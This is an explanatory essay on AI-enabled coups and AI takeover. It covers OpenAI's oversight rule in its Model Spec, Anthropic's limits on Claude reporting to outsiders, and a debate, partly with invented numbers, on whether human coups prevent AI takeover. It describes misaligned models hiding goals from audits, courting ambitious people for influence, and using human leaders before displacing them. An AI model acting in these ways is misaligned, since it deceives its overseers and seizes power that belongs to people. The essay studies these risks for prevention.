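OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI published a new edition on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new edition is meant to help models use good judgement where their instructions give no guidance, while staying faithful to human oversight.

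日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) describes a new rule on supporting human oversight. Under this rule, a model must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop it, and it must not hide relevant information or evade monitoring, even indirectly. If it notices signs of dangerous or hidden behaviour, or disagrees with an authorised decision, it should raise the concern through legitimate channels where these exist. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) lists compromised oversight among the things a model should flag.

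The rule is at the document's highest level, so no instruction in a conversation can override it, even one from an executive. It also says that a model's judgement doesn't take priority over the legitimate decisions of the people responsible for governing it. The word "legitimate" leaves a model some room to refuse a plotter's instructions. But the rule doesn't require OpenAI to create a channel for reporting to anyone outside the company, and a model that bypassed the monitoring to build one would break the rule.

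The Model Spec applies to models in ChatGPT and the OpenAI API. It may therefore not cover an unreleased model that only a few insiders can use, which is the kind a plotter would want. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, points out that the Model Spec describes intended behaviour and that OpenAI says its models in public use don't yet fully match it.

In the January 2026 text, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now. They accept that it could in principle be justified for severe misconduct, after other options have failed. But they think that Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, that a mistake could do serious harm, and that society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude can still object, decline to take part, or use a reporting channel that someone with the authority to do so has given it.

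Under both companies' rules, a model can warn outsiders only if someone with authority has already given it a channel to reach them. This is sensible protection against a misaligned or deceived model, but the person with that authority may be the one plotting a power grab. A developer that wants its models to be able to warn outsiders in that case has to set up the channel before anyone has a reason to oppose it, and make sure that management alone can't close it.

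Companies' reporting on their models is further along than reporting by models on company staff. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which contains six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models and a procedure for future disclosures. The procedure does not cover what the models learn about OpenAI's staff.

### Why a plotter has to trust unchecked AI

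The two threats mostly call for different choices about using AI as a guard or a witness. But preventing power grabs may also help prevent AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems seize power for themselves. Finnveden, who co-wrote the coup report and works at Redwood Research, argued this in an online discussion of the report. A leader who attempts a coup with AI has to trust the AI to seize power, and can't easily use people to keep it under control because most people would oppose the plan. It would then be very easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself.

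Other commenters in the discussion argued that a plotter might train models to hide a loyalty from every audit, which would also teach them to hide goals of their own. The plotter might also carry out an AI adviser's plan without fully understanding it or letting anyone independent check it. They added that a misaligned model could even encourage such plots by offering ambitious people more power, gaining influence each time one of them accepted. However, Forethought notes that a leader is less likely to attempt a coup with AI systems that are obviously misaligned, so the danger comes from systems that seem loyal.

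Finnveden was responding to a dispute over whether coups deserve much attention. One commenter argued that a human takeover might be the better outcome if it is a tenth as bad as an AI takeover and also ends the race that makes AI takeover likely. On those assumptions, a human takeover reduces the expected harm whenever the chance of AI takeover is above 10 per cent.

This reasoning treats the two dangers as independent, and an example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this assumption. The example has 100 cases in which a leader could attempt a coup with AI, and the AI is secretly misaligned in 30 of them. Without a coup, the leader's colleagues catch the misalignment in ten of the 30, which leaves 20 AI takeovers. Each AI takeover counts as one unit of harm, and each human takeover counts as a tenth of a unit.

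| | AI takeovers | Human takeovers | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coups | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Coups, if a coup always prevents AI takeover | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Coups, if misaligned AI keeps the power it seizes | 30 | 70 | 37 |

The commenter's assumption gives the second row and Finnveden's gives the third. Under Finnveden's assumption, leaders' coups succeed only in the 70 cases where the AI is aligned and would not have taken over anyway. The coups therefore prevent no AI takeovers, and they cause ten more because the leaders push their colleagues aside.

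The participants also disagreed about what would happen after a successful coup. Finnveden thought the remaining risk of AI takeover would be much lower, partly because the domestic race would be over and partly because an AI that hands power to a person is probably aligned. Another participant doubted this, arguing that the international race might continue and that a misaligned system might keep a human leader in place for as long as the leader was useful. The same participant argued that a world that had failed to prevent a coup had probably also neglected basic alignment work. Finnveden replied that a country with a large lead could soon end the international race too, but conceded that this wouldn't hold if the race was close. Part of the disagreement was about definitions, because it isn't clear whether a coup counts as a human or an AI takeover if the AI is certain to displace the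 leader later.

Finnveden did not conclude that every measure against coups also protects well against AI. Anyone who thinks a human takeover would be much less bad than an AI takeover should check how each measure affects the risk of AI takeover. An audit for secret loyalties is easy to justify because it can also uncover unintended goals. Letting models contact outsiders is harder to justify and would need at least the narrow limits described above.
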